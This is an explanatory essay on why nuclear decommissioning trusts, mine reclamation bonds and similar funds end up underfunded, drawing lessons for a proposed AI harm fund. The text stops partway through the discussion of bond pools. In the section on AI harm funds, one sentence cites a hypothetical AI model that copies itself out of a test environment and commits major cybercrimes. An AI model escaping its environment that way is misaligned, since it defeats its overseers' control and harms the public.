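# Why decommissioning and cleanup funds end up underfunded, and what AI harm funds should learn

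## What cleanup and compensation funds promise, and what "underfunded" means

Decommissioning, cleanup and compensation funds hold money for damage that an industry will cause, may cause or has already caused. Many governments require the owners of reactors, mines, oil wells, landfills and tankers to prove in advance that they can pay for dismantling, restoration or compensation. This proof is called financial assurance, and it can be cash, a bond, insurance or a guarantee. It often falls short of the expected cost. In June 2023, the US Interior Department held about $3.5 billion in bonds to cover an estimated $40 billion to $70 billion in costs for plugging offshore wells and removing platforms, according to *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress.

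### Why the state asks for money in advance

The law in most places already makes polluters pay for what they damage. But this liability works only if the company is solvent, as Boyd (2001) explains in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, a review of American assurance rules. Bankruptcy can wipe out environmental claims. A company can also sell its assets and dissolve before the damage shows, which may take decades. Boyd cites a government study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms, 37 of which had assurance obligations larger than their net worth.

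A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Its victims then receive less than they are owed. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how being judgment-proof also changes the company's behavior for the worse before any accident.

Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cause $1 billion of damage. Its owners can lose no more than the $100 million, so the firm takes only a tenth of the harm into account. The expected loss (each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then summed) is $10 million a year, but the firm's own expected payment is $1 million. A safety system costing $2 million a year that halved the chance of an accident would reduce the expected loss by $5 million a year. The firm would not buy it, because its own expected payment would fall by only $500,000.

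Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. Society is best off at the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*. The firm instead minimises *x + p(x)·min(y, h)*, so it spends too little on care whenever *y* is smaller than *h*. The same gap distorts the firm's decision to enter the business. It will run a plant that earns it more than $1 million a year, even if those earnings are much less than the $10 million of expected harm.

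Insurance would close some of the gap, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy any, because nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that otherwise fall on somebody else. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm buys no cover, which is the basic argument for making insurance compulsory.

It is unclear how far real companies behave like this. Boyd reports that the economists Ringleb and Wiggins compared hazardous and less hazardous American industries in 1967 and 1980, before and after strict liability (liability without proof of fault) became routine. They estimated that the change increased the number of small corporations by about 20%, which suggests that some owners kept risky work in companies with little to lose. In Shavell's model, the distortion is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm can then escape liability by taking proper care. Trout (2025),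 in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that the model counts only a firm's current assets and leaves out future profits, which a thriving company would also lose in bankruptcy. The problem is therefore probably worst for small firms and declining industries, which include many owners of old mines and wells.

### The price of cover: moral hazard

Forcing firms to carry insurance creates a second problem, moral hazard, in which firms take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Whether this cancels the benefit of the insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. If it can, full cover for the $100 million firm costs $10 million a year without the safety system and $5 million with it, so the firm now installs the system. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care at all.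 Without insurance, the firm would at least have its own $100 million at stake.

The state could instead admit only firms with enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this does not weaken firms' incentive to take care, but it shuts out some firms whose activity is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause. In his model, the best asset requirement is always less than the full harm. Both remedies therefore have drawbacks, and most real schemes combine them. Their insurers inspect the company, leave it to bear part of each loss, and charge more for worse risks.

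Moral hazard can arise without an insurance policy. Boyd criticises state funds that clean up after leaking petrol tanks because the fuel taxes that financed them did not depend on a station's safety record, so a careful owner gained nothing. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that judgment-proofness is itself a form of moral hazard, with the public as the unwilling insurer.

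### Four kinds of obligation

Boyd distinguishes known work, which calls for a guarantee that someone will do it, from uncertain liabilities, which call for insurance. A single landfill can involve both, since its owner will have to cap and monitor it and may also have to pay for groundwater contamination. Dividing obligations into four kinds rather than two makes it easier to judge whether a fund is large enough.

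Every nuclear reactor will close and somebody will have to take it apart, so the bill is nearly certain, though far in the future. The size of the bill, its date and how much the money saved to pay it will earn until then are uncertain.

Mine and well operators are supposed to restore the land or plug the well themselves, and many do, so others pay only if an operator defaults. The burden then falls on local communities, taxpayers and the environment, according to *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* (Mackie and Besco, 2020). The fund's exposure therefore depends as much on companies' financial health as on the cost of the work.

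The polluters responsible for old toxic sites are often gone, and collecting money now cannot deter dumping that has already happened. The remaining problems are settling the dispute over who should pay and keeping them paying for as long as the cleanup lasts.

Oil spills and reactor accidents are rare, and their size isn't known in advance. They cost little or nothing in most years, but one year may cost more than all the others combined. Past claims are a poor guide to this kind of risk, which is called tail risk.

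### The instruments

For known work, the safest instrument is cash in a trust that pays out only with the regulator's consent. A surety bond, which the operator buys, is a third party's promise to pay a fixed sum if the operator does not do the work. The surety can claim the money back from the operator, so the bond's price mostly reflects the operator's chance of going bankrupt. A self-bond is the operator's own promise to pay, with no collateral or third-party backing. It is cheap, but weakest when the regulator needs it. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (GAO, 2018) reports that, according to officials and other parties, a self-bond is difficult to replace once the operator no longer qualifies for one. A bond pool is a shared fund that collects fees from many operators and covers only part of their combined obligations. West Virginia's pool for coal mines draws on a state tax on mining and makes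 up the difference when a bankrupt company's own bonds are too small, according to West Virginia University.

Cover for accidents usually comes in layers:

- The retention is the first part of a loss, which the responsible company pays itself. It keeps some of the company's own money at risk and so limits moral hazard.
- The prefunded layer is the part of the cover that exists as cash or safe assets before any loss.
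- A retrospective assessment is a payment that every member of an industry must make after one of them causes a large loss. It ties up no money beforehand, but it is worth only what the members can pay on the day.
- A mutual is an insurer that belongs to the companies it insures. Since each member pays for the others' accidents, each has a reason to watch the others.
- A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors earn a high yield and lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs.
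- The backstop is the state's promise, explicit or assumed, to pay what the other layers do not. An assumed backstop is still a cost to the public, though nobody has priced it.

### Two meanings of "underfunded"

When the bill is known, a fund is underfunded if its funding ratio is below one. That ratio is the fund's assets divided by the present value of what it is expected to pay. Present value is the sum that would grow to meet the bill by its due date, so the ratio depends on the assumed return as well as on the fund's assets. A bill of $1 billion at today's prices, due in 40 years, needs $453 million now if the money earns 2% a year above inflation and $208 million if it earns 4%. A fund holding $300 million has a ratio of 0.66 at the lower return and 1.44 at the higher one. A fund with a ratio below one may still be on schedule if it is halfway through its collecting years and the remaining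 contributions arrive.

The ratio of funds to estimated cost is harder to interpret when the government pays only if companies default, as with American offshore wells. Bonds there came to between 5 and 9 cents per dollar of estimated cost, but Opportune (2026), a consultancy arguing the industry's side, points out that federal rules keep earlier owners liable for wells they have sold and that taxpayers have rarely had to pay. The $40 billion to $70 billion is therefore an upper bound on public exposure, not a forecast of loss.

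A fund's total can also make it look better funded than it is. *Repairing the Damage* (2021), a report by the environmental group Appalachian Voices, counted $3.8 billion of bonds against $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion of outstanding restoration at coal mines in seven eastern states. A bond for one mine often cannot pay for cleanup at another, so some mines may lack money even where the total looks adequate. Defaults also tend to happen together, because a shrinking industry has fewer healthy companies to take over the sites of failed ones.

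For accident funds, the useful test is the probability, over a stated period, that cash plus callable money (what the fund has a right to collect after the event) will cover the loss. The fund is underfunded if that probability is too low. The minimum acceptable probability is a political choice, and a government that has not made it cannot say whether its fund is adequate.

The two tests give the same result when the size and date of the bill are fixed, but different results when the loss is uncertain. For example, an industry might face a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. Its expected loss over 30 years is $3 billion, ignoring interest. The table compares two ways of preparing for this risk.

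| | Cash only | Cash plus assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in hand | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Callable from members | none | $9 billion |
| Funding ratio | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Chance of covering all losses over 30 years | 74% | 96% |

The cash-only fund passes the first test, but there is a 26% chance of at least one accident, and the fund could then pay less than a third of the damage. The other fund fails the first test badly but runs short only if there are two or more accidents. Its 96% figure assumes that the members can pay $9 billion when asked, which is doubtful if the accident has also ruined their business.

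The two tests also serve different purposes. A firm has the right incentives if it pays its expected loss in advance, at a rate that falls as it becomes safer. Victims need enough to cover the actual loss, which may be a hundred times larger, so a well-priced levy can still leave them almost uncompensated.

### Where an AI harm fund fits

An AI harm fund would collect money from AI developers, before or after an event, to compensate people harmed by AI systems. It would most closely resemble the funds that cover accidents. Trout classifies an AI model that copies itself out of a test environment and commits major cybercrimes with a reactor meltdown and an oil-rig spill. Some AI harm is slower. Trout places the repeated copying of protected works alongside an industrial site that steadily leaks small amounts of toxins. Such harm can build up, as it did at the old toxic sites, until some of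 the companies responsible no longer exist.

Whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, but that many start-ups might not be able to. Friedman doubts that any single developer could pay for harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost $16 trillion in the United States alone. For extreme risks, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, look beyond ordinary insurance to a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

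Setting up an AI harm fund involves the same steps as setting up the older funds, and the sections below cover them in order: estimating the bill, choosing who holds the money, keeping contributions coming, and deciding how much coverage to provide for rare, large accidents. The work is harder for AI because estimates of the largest losses differ by orders of magnitude, and the developers hold much of the information needed to narrow that range.

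## Estimating the bill: nuclear decommissioning

Some nuclear decommissioning funds have fallen short, even though decommissioning should be the easiest of the four kinds of obligation to fund. Owners can save from decades of electricity sales, and engineers have already dismantled several reactors. The shortfalls usually arose because someone underestimated the cost or assumed too high an investment return, and the error went uncorrected for years. A separate system, described later, covers reactor accidents.

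### How to size the fund

An owner needs to know what the work would cost at today's prices (*C*), how many years remain until the bill (*T*), how fast the cost will rise (*g*) and what the savings will earn (*r*). Both rates are real, meaning that they leave out general inflation. A single deposit that would pay the whole bill is then

*D = C × [(1 + g) / (1 + r)]ᵀ*

If costs do not rise in real terms and the return is 4%, this gives the $208 million deposit from the earlier example, where a $1 billion bill is due in 40 years. If the money earns only 2%, that deposit grows to $460 million and pays 46% of the bill. If the cost also rises by 2% a year, the bill reaches $2.2 billion and the same $460 million pays 21% of it. Waiting longer does not help in that last case, because the savings and the bill grow at the same rate. The share of the bill that the deposit covers depends on the gap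 between the two rates, so being too optimistic about both makes the shortfall larger.

Most owners save in yearly instalments instead. The payment needed at the end of each year is

*A = C(1 + g)ᵀ × r / [(1 + r)ᵀ − 1]*

The table applies this to the same $1 billion bill. The last column shows what share of the bill an owner would cover by paying $10.5 million a year, the amount that looked sufficient at a 4% return.

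| Real return | Real rise in cost | Payment needed each year | Share covered by $10.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | $10.5 million | 100% |
| 2% | none | $16.6 million | 64% |
| 2% | 2% a year | $36.6 million | 29% |

Low returns hurt instalments less than a single deposit, because the later payments have less time to grow anyway. Instalments also let the owner correct the plan, though the payments needed rise quickly with delay. Suppose the owner pays $10.5 million a year for 20 years and then learns that the bottom row of the table is correct. It must now pay $75 million a year for the remaining 20 years. If it learns this only five years before the bill is due, it must pay $313 million a year, when the reactor has little time left to earn the money.

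### The American formula

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires each owner to show that it will have at least a minimum sum for decommissioning. Most owners build up the money in a trust fund and generally cannot spend it on anything else.

A formula sets the minimum from the reactor's type and thermal capacity. For a large pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, the minimum is $105 million in 1986 dollars. For a smaller one, it is $75 million plus $8,800 per megawatt of thermal capacity. Boiling-water reactors have higher figures, up to $135 million. The owner then multiplies the figure by an index that weights labor at 65%, radioactive waste burial at 22% and energy at 13%. For Braidwood 1 in Illinois, the $105 million had become $559 million by the end of 2024.

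The index is recent, but the quantities of work behind it come from two studies published in 1978 and 1980, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012). The NRC put the formula into its rules in 1988. The agency's inspector general suggested in 2000 that the formula might be out of date and repeated the point in 2006. *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight*, a 2025 report for the inspector general, found that the base amounts were still unchanged in August of that year.

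The formula does not account for the condition of the site, so a plant with contaminated soil can have the same minimum as one with clean soil. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists the same minimum, $558,822,758, for Braidwood 1, its neighbor Byron 1, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas.

GAO tested the formula on 12 reactors whose owners had made a detailed estimate for the same year. The formula gave 57% to 76% of the owner's estimate at five of them, and 84% to 103% at the other seven. The widest gap was in 2010, at a reactor five years from the end of its original license, where the formula gave $474 million and the owner estimated $836 million. Twelve reactors are a small sample, and GAO chose them because both figures were available, so the results can't establish the formula's average error across the whole fleet.

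The NRC answered that the formula was meant to secure only the "bulk" of the money. GAO objected that the agency had never defined "bulk" and so could not tell whether the formula worked. GAO also found that the agency had not done a risk analysis, which would have indicated how much to add in case costs exceeded expectations. The NRC thought a definition unnecessary because owners must submit later estimates, a preliminary one about five years before closing and a full site estimate no later than two years after closing. As the instalment arithmetic suggests, an owner who discovers a large gap five years before closing has little time to make it up.

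The formula also leaves out whole categories of work. It covers removing radioactive contamination until the NRC can end the license, but not managing spent fuel until the Department of Energy takes it away or cleaning up nonradioactive pollutants such as acids and heavy metals. Owners have to pay for that work from other funds. GAO removed these costs from the owners' estimates before making its comparison, so they do not explain the gaps it found.

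They do explain much of a larger gap that Callan, an investment consultancy that surveys the trusts, found in 2020. The median site estimate of the full cost was 1.86 times the formula amount. Callan assumed that ending the license makes up 60% to 70% of the full cost, and concluded that the formula roughly matched that part. On those numbers, the formula would cover between 77% and 90% of the cost of ending the license. That is close enough for a rough check but still short, and it falls within GAO's range.

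### Why American trusts are nearly full

The trusts are not badly short, even though the minimum is so old. At the end of 2024 they held about $100 billion against estimated costs of just over $100 billion, according to Callan's latest study. They had covered 82.5% of the cost two years earlier and stayed near 70% in the decade to 2016. Trusts of investor-owned utilities stood at 103.7%, and those of public power companies at 76.4%.

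Callan divides a trust's assets by the cost at today's prices, without discounting. This amounts to assuming that investments will only keep up with costs, so a ratio of 100% is a stricter standard than under the usual present-value method. Callan also uses the owners' site estimates where they exist. In 2024 these totaled $65 billion, while the formula would have given $33 billion for the same plants.

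Most of the improvement came from the stock market. Assets rose by 23%, or roughly $19 billion, in two years, while the S&P 500 index of American shares returned 58%. The median investor-owned trust had 64% of its money in shares. Owners paid in $371 million in 2022 and $163 million in 2024, and even two years at the higher rate would have supplied only about 4% of the increase.

Falling share prices can also bring the ratio back down. In 2022, as American shares fell by 18% and bonds by 13%, the trusts' cover dropped by 14 percentage points to 83%. The financial crisis had a similar effect. In 2009 the NRC found that the trusts of 27 of the 104 operating reactors were short by more than $2.4 billion in total. Those shortfalls did not last, partly because the owners had years to let the investments recover, but an owner whose reactor closes just after a crash has less time.

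License extensions gave owners more of that time. American licenses originally ran for 40 years, and by about 2017 the NRC had granted 20-year extensions to 84 of the 99 reactors then operating. An extension affects the NRC's own test, which projects each trust forward to the day the reactor closes. It does not directly change Callan's ratio, which does not depend on dates.

At the end of 2024, for example, the trust for Braidwood 1 held $498 million, less than the $559 million minimum. In the NRC's table, the balance reaches $770 million by closure in October 2046, which matches growth of 2% a year above inflation. Without its 20-year extension, the reactor would have closed in 2026, and the same growth would have left about $516 million. The extension therefore turned a projected shortfall of $43 million into a projected surplus of $211 million without new contributions.

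In February 2026, the NRC's latest *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (2026) reported no shortfalls at any of the 94 operating reactors, whose trusts held $84 billion. Only four licensees gave site estimates, and the staff judged nearly all the other reactors against the NRC's minimum funding formula. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the trusts meet the minimum than that they will cover the full bill.

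Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania shows how much the NRC's conclusion can depend on what a trust earns after the reactor closes. The reactor is due to close in 2036, when the agency expects its trust to hold $415 million. The owner's site-specific estimate of the decommissioning cost is $921 million, so the trust would cover 45% of the cost on closing day. The NRC does not call this a shortfall, because its staff also count what the trust will earn during decommissioning. An owner may leave a closed reactor standing while its radioactivity decays, and has 60 years to finish decommissioning.

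For reactors in decommissioning, NRC rules allow owners to assume a real return of no more than 2%. At that rate, $415 million would take about 40 years to grow to $921 million with no withdrawals. If the cost of the work rose 1% a year faster than general inflation, the money would take 81 years to catch up, well past the deadline. The staff's calculation is more detailed because it tracks withdrawals year by year, but it also relies on returns staying ahead of costs for decades.

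Reactors that have already closed are fairly well funded. Of the 21 with a trust balance listed in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning*, 15 had more than the estimated cost of the remaining radiological work. Some of the others can draw on further money. The trust for Fermi 1 in Michigan held $3.1 million against a remaining cost of $27.5 million, and its owner, DTE Energy, has guaranteed the difference. The trust for Three Mile Island 1 held $633 million against $892 million, but has until 2081, the planned completion date, to make up the shortfall. The reactor's owner now intends to restart it, partly because data centers need more electricity, so the date when decommissioning money is needed can change even after a reactor closes.

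A larger fund balance does not ensure that the money is spent well. A 2025 assessment by the consultancy Crowe for the NRC Office of the Inspector General found the agency's oversight adequate overall. It also compared estimated with actual costs in 62 reports that owners of closed reactors filed between 2020 and 2024. Spending exceeded the estimate in 49 of them, and in 11 of those the owner gave no explanation. Some of the overruns only reflect work done earlier than planned, so they do not prove that the final bills will be higher. But if timing were the only cause, one would expect more reports to show spending below the estimate.

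Crowe found that the NRC's financial staff check whether a trust holds enough money but do not review in detail how owners spend it. The site inspectors who ask about spending have no financial training, and the agency rarely makes the spot checks its procedures allow. Inspectors still found that the trusts of four plants, all owned by the decommissioning company Holtec, had paid a total of $266,000 for things unrelated to decommissioning. That is trivial beside $95 billion, but with few checks and no financial training, the inspectors may have missed other cases.

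### The British fund and its guarantor

Britain started with a similar plan, but the taxpayer became the main contributor. When the government privatised British Energy in 1996, it set up a separate fund, with an endowment of about £0.2 billion, to help decommission the company's eight nuclear stations. The company was to meet the remaining liabilities. By 2005 the company was in financial trouble, and the government restructured it and promised to cover any shortfall in the fund, which was renamed the Nuclear Liabilities Fund (Nuclear Liabilities Fund, *History*).

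The restructuring also gave the fund a claim on British Energy's cash that it could turn into shares. The fund sold those shares for £2.3 billion in 2007 and £4.4 billion in 2009, when French-owned EDF Energy bought the business. For a while this looked like a good solution, because the fund had taken part of the company's value before anyone else could.

The estimated cost of decommissioning the eight stations, seven of which use advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), rose from £12.6 billion in 2004–05 to £23.5 billion in 2021, both at 2020–21 prices. According to the National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022), the fund held £14.8 billion in March 2021, which was 63% of the undiscounted estimate. The trustees expected investment growth to close the gap, because final site clearance lies more than a century after the stations stop generating.

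But much of the uncertainty is in near-term costs, where the fund's growth helps least. EDF estimated that removing the fuel from the seven gas-cooled stations would cost between £3.1 billion and £8.0 billion. A closed station costs around £140 million a year to look after while it still holds fuel, and £25 million to £35 million a year once the fuel is gone. The fund pays for both defuelling and upkeep from the day a station closes. When a fault forced Dungeness B to close earlier than planned, the auditors expected this to add £0.5 billion to £1 billion to the bill. Delays in defuelling a British station therefore drain the fund quickly, whereas an American owner who waits can let the trust grow.

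Under EDF's 2005 contract, the fund reimbursed all qualifying decommissioning costs, and the government had few powers to reject a plan as too expensive. A government review in 2015 found that EDF had no financial incentive to work efficiently. Ministers renegotiated the contract in 2021. EDF can now gain or lose up to £100 million depending on its performance, and each station passes to the state's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority once its fuel has been removed. Hunterston B, the first station to finish removing its fuel, did so on time and within budget in 2025. That is encouraging, but it is only one station, and the state rather than EDF now carries the risk for the century of work that follows.

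Taxpayers meanwhile paid £10.7 billion into the fund. The first £5.1 billion, in 2020, followed years of low returns and a rise of more than £2 billion in estimated costs. The other £5.6 billion, more than half of the total, came in 2022, mainly because the government had raised the rate of corporation tax, which the fund has to pay on its returns. Part of the money will therefore return to the Treasury as tax.

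The fund's investments were similarly circular, because most of its money sits in the National Loans Fund, the government's own account for borrowing and lending. Over the five years to March 2025, the whole fund earned 3.6% a year, against the roughly 4.8% it needed to meet its liabilities, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025). If that gap lasted for 50 years, a deposit would end up 44% smaller than planned. The part of the fund invested in shares, property, infrastructure and private companies earned 7.7% a year. Higher interest rates lifted the fund's total return above its target in the last of the five years.

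By April 2026 the Nuclear Liabilities Fund held £16.2 billion in government deposits and £4.5 billion in other investments. It planned to pay the next few decades' bills from the deposits and leave the investments to grow. The fund's *Hunterston B becomes first UK AGR Site to transfer to Government* (2026) projected that the investments would then cover every cost from the 2050s to the 2120s. Before inflation and tax, the £4.5 billion would grow to about £35 billion by 2055 at the fund's target return of 7.3% a year, but only to about £20 billion at 5.3%.

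### The decision to stop pre-funding

A few months later the government had changed its approach. On 6 July 2026 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, wrote to the top officials at the Treasury and the energy department about what it called the "decision to no longer pre-fund decommissioning" (*Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury*, 2026).

The decision is consistent with a general Treasury rule, which the trade union Prospect quoted in a letter about pensions: "In general, government does not pre-fund future liabilities." The Treasury's reason is opportunity cost. While money sits in a fund for decades, the state can't spend it on something else or use it to reduce its debt.

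This fund is a strong case for the rule. The state guarantees it, the state will own the gas-cooled stations, and 78% of the assets were deposits with the state. Those deposits bring in no outside money. They are promises to pay that future taxpayers will have to honor, much as they would the guarantee. The argument is weaker for the £4.5 billion in other investments, which had returned 6.9% a year over the past decade. If the state stops investing, it gives up that return but also avoids the risk of losses.

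Another argument for keeping a fund is more political than financial. Trustees with a legal duty to pay for decommissioning must publish a target and explain each year whether they are meeting it. An energy department without a fund has to compete with hospitals and schools for the money in every budget, and it can save money in any one year by postponing the work, even though each year a station stays fuelled costs £140 million.

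The fund kept operating after the decision. In September it gave the investment company Brookfield an initial $1 billion to manage, with the stated aim of covering future costs "without unnecessary reliance on taxpayers" (IPE, *UK Nuclear Liabilities Fund selects Brookfield to manage initial $1bn*, 2026). In October, Hinkley Point B became the second station to pass to the state (World Nuclear News, *Hinkley Point B becomes second AGR plant transferred for decommissioning*, 2026).

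The state is also exposed to shortfalls at new stations. Sizewell C, under construction in Suffolk, will have its own decommissioning fund, but taxpayers will pay any final shortfall. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) listed this among the public risks that make it hard to justify annual returns of more than 10% for the private investors.

### Late and early corrections

Sellafield, in north-west England, shows how large a late correction to a cleanup estimate can be. Britain reprocessed spent nuclear fuel there until 2022, and taxpayers now pay for most of the cleanup year by year. In February 2026 the energy department asked Parliament to approve a £29 billion increase in its provision for nuclear decommissioning, the sum in its accounts for work still to be done. It attributed the increase mainly to a comprehensive review of the plan for Sellafield and a new estimate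 for the underground waste repository, according to a summary of the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero Supplementary Estimate Memorandum 2025-26* (2026).

That revision is larger than the 2021 estimate for all eight of EDF's stations. It also came after the reprocessing had ended, when the state could no longer add the cost to the price of the service. The department can correct its accounts at any time, but the customers who benefited from the work will not pay any of the difference.

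Sweden tries to find errors in cost estimates while its reactors are still earning revenue. Reactor owners pay a fee on every kilowatt-hour into a state-run fund, which covers dismantling and spent fuel disposal. About every three years, a waste company that the owners control submits a new estimate of the remaining cost. A state agency reviews it and recommends fees for the next period. The owners must also provide guarantees for fees they have not yet paid and for costs above the estimate.

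The review has changed what owners pay. The government raised the average fee for 2015 to 2017 from about 2.2 to 4 öre (hundredths of a krona) per kilowatt-hour, after the regulator concluded that costs would be higher and returns lower than the industry expected. Low electricity prices were already straining the companies when the fee rose by about 80%, but they still had electricity to sell. In 2015 the owners of four of the country's ten reactors decided to close them early. Because the fee is charged on output, it ends when a reactor stops generating, and the guarantees exist for this situation.

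### Who made the estimate, and who gained from it

In the United States, investment returns caused the large changes in funding in recent years. Estimated costs stayed close to $100 billion between 2021 and 2024, while the share the trusts covered fell from 97% to 83% and then recovered. The error in the cost estimates comes from the formula used to make them, and it does less harm today because rising share prices have made up for it. In Britain, the estimated cost nearly doubled, and investment returns were too low even before the tax on them went up. At Sellafield, the error was entirely in the cost estimate because there was no fund to earn a return.

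Plant operators had different incentives to misestimate decommissioning costs. An American owner can contribute less if its estimate is low, so the NRC needs a minimum, and it matters if that minimum is outdated. EDF estimated the cost of work for which the British fund would reimburse it, so the company lost nothing by estimating high. Operators in both countries knew their plants better than the regulator or the fund did, and AI developers would have the same advantage over anyone pricing their risks. Swedish owners also have this advantage and would gain from a low estimate, but they have to defend their estimate every few years before an agency that does not pay the fees, and they have to post guarantees in case both they and the agency are wrong.

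## Choosing who holds the money: bonds for mines and wells

A good cost estimate helps only if somebody still has the money when the operator fails. American reactor owners mostly save in trusts, but mining and drilling companies can often use cheaper forms of financial assurance. These are cheaper mainly because the operator hands over less in advance, so the regulator has to rely on an insurer, other operators or the company itself.

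Coal companies have had the widest choice. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires them to provide enough financial assurance for the regulator to finish restoring the land if they do not. Restoration usually means returning the ground to its original shape and replanting it. The company must then show that the plants have survived for five years, or ten in drier areas, so the assurance has to last long after the mine stops earning money. According to GAO's 2018 review, state and federal regulators held about $10.2 billion for this work in 2017.

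Suppose restoring a mine will cost $100 million and the operator goes bankrupt before starting the work. The table compares the regulator's position under four instruments.

| Instrument | What the operator gives up beforehand | What the regulator has after the default | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in a trust | $100 million | The money and its investment returns | Investments lose value |
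| Surety bond | Some collateral and a yearly premium | A claim on the surety for $100 million | The surety fails too |
| Bond pool | A smaller bond and regular fees | The smaller bond and a claim on the pool | Several members default together |
| Self-bond | Nothing | A claim on the bankrupt company | The company has little left |

All four also fall short if the $100 million estimate was too low.

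### Cash in a trust

Money in a properly drafted trust no longer belongs to the operator, so the operator's other creditors generally cannot take it. But locking up so much cash is costly, so few companies choose a trust when a surety bond is available.

Trusts are most useful for work with no end date, which sureties are reluctant to guarantee. For example, mining can expose minerals and heavy metals to air and water, and the resulting acid drainage may need treatment for generations. According to GAO, regulators have difficulty getting more money from an operator when long-term water treatment unexpectedly becomes necessary.

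Pennsylvania uses trusts for this purpose. A mining company pays in a lump sum or instalments, and the investment returns are meant to cover treatment indefinitely. If treatment costs *c* a year at today's prices and the trust earns a real return of *r*, the trust needs *c / r*. Treatment costing $100,000 a year therefore requires $2.5 million at a 4% return and $5 million at 2%. Replacing a $1 million treatment plant every 25 years adds $0.6 million at 4% or $1.6 million at 2%.

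Most of Pennsylvania's treatment trusts were fully funded by July 2025. As with reactors, that result depends on the assumed return, and a trust that is exactly full at 4% would be less than half full at 2%. But the design avoids several problems with the other instruments. Each trust covers the water from particular mines and is sized to the cost of treating it, and the company pays while it is still in business. The state can also check the cost estimate against years of treatment bills.

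### Surety bonds

A mine operator pays a surety a premium for a bond and usually posts collateral. If the operator defaults, the regulator may let the surety restore the mine instead of paying out the bond, as EHS Daily Advisor explains. The surety could lose the part of the bond that the collateral doesn't cover, so it has a reason to examine the operator's finances before issuing the bond.

The bond limits what the surety owes, so a low estimate of the cleanup cost leaves the regulator short even if the surety can pay. Companies forfeited more than 450 coal bonds of various types in 13 states between July 2007 and June 2016, according to GAO findings reported in Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*. States reported that nearly a quarter of these bonds were too small to pay for the cleanup, and they did not yet know whether another quarter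 would be enough.

The surety can also fail. Six surety companies became insolvent between 1985 and 1987, and coal operators had to replace about 1,300 bonds worth some $50 million, according to GAO's *The Availability of Reclamation Bonds for Surface Coal Mining*. In an earlier count, GAO's *Surface Mining* reported that large operators had replaced 75% of the value of their affected bonds, but small operators, which were the most likely to default, had replaced only 10%.

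More recently, ERP Environmental Fund took over many of a bankrupt coal company's mines in West Virginia. When ERP ran out of money in 2020, its bonds covered about half of the estimated cleanup cost. The surety that backed them was also financially weak and might have failed if the state had demanded the full amount. The state asked a court to put a receiver in charge of the mines instead of immediately collecting the bonds. It feared that taking over so many sites at once would overwhelm its bond pool, which would have had to pay the rest.

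ERP's case combined two problems that a regulator could have noticed earlier. A surety that guarantees many mines in one declining industry may face all the claims at once, so the regulator needs to know how much of that risk a single surety carries. People GAO interviewed in 2018 said that regulators sometimes found it hard to judge whether a surety was financially stable.

The collateral that sureties require can also be a poor warning of a company's failure. Cloud Peak Energy, a large coal producer, replaced its self-bonds with surety bonds in 2016 and at first posted collateral equal to 15% of the bonds' value. By October 2017 its sureties required only 5.5%, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for the Western Organization of Resource Councils, a network of community groups. Cloud Peak filed for bankruptcy in May 2019. The public was still better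 protected than it would have been with self-bonds, because the sureties had taken on the risk.

### Bond pools

A bond pool can work well if defaults are rare and unrelated, since many companies share the cost of each one. It also helps small companies that sureties would refuse or charge heavily.

In 2021, West Virginia's pool received 27.9 cents for each ton of coal, and the law capped a company's own bond at $5,000 an acre. Virginia lets qualifying companies either post a bond for the full estimated cleanup cost or join a pool, whose members post a bond based on acreage and pay a tax per ton.

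Neither tonnage nor acreage measures the risk well. Suppose two mines each produce a million tons a year. The first has a 1% yearly chance of default, which would leave the pool to pay $10 million. The second has a 5% yearly chance of default, which would leave the pool to pay $40 million, perhaps because its water needs treatment. The expected loss is $100,000 a year from the first mine and $2 million from the second. A uniform fee would have to be $1.05 a ton to cover both, so the safer mine would pay more than ten times its expected loss and the riskier mine would pay just over half of its expected loss.

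If membership is optional, the owner of the safer mine has a good reason to leave and buy a surety bond. The pool would then have to charge the remaining mine $2 a ton. If membership is compulsory, that owner can't leave, but like the petrol stations that Boyd described, it gains nothing from reducing its risk.

A fee per ton also brings in less money when coal demand falls, which is when more companies default. At West Virginia's 2021 rate, a drop in output from 80 million to 60 million tons would cut yearly revenue from $22 million to $17 million. A mine that has stopped producing pays nothing, although its land still needs restoring. The risk is greater when a pool has a few large members, because a default by one of them can leave a shortfall that the others would need years to repay.

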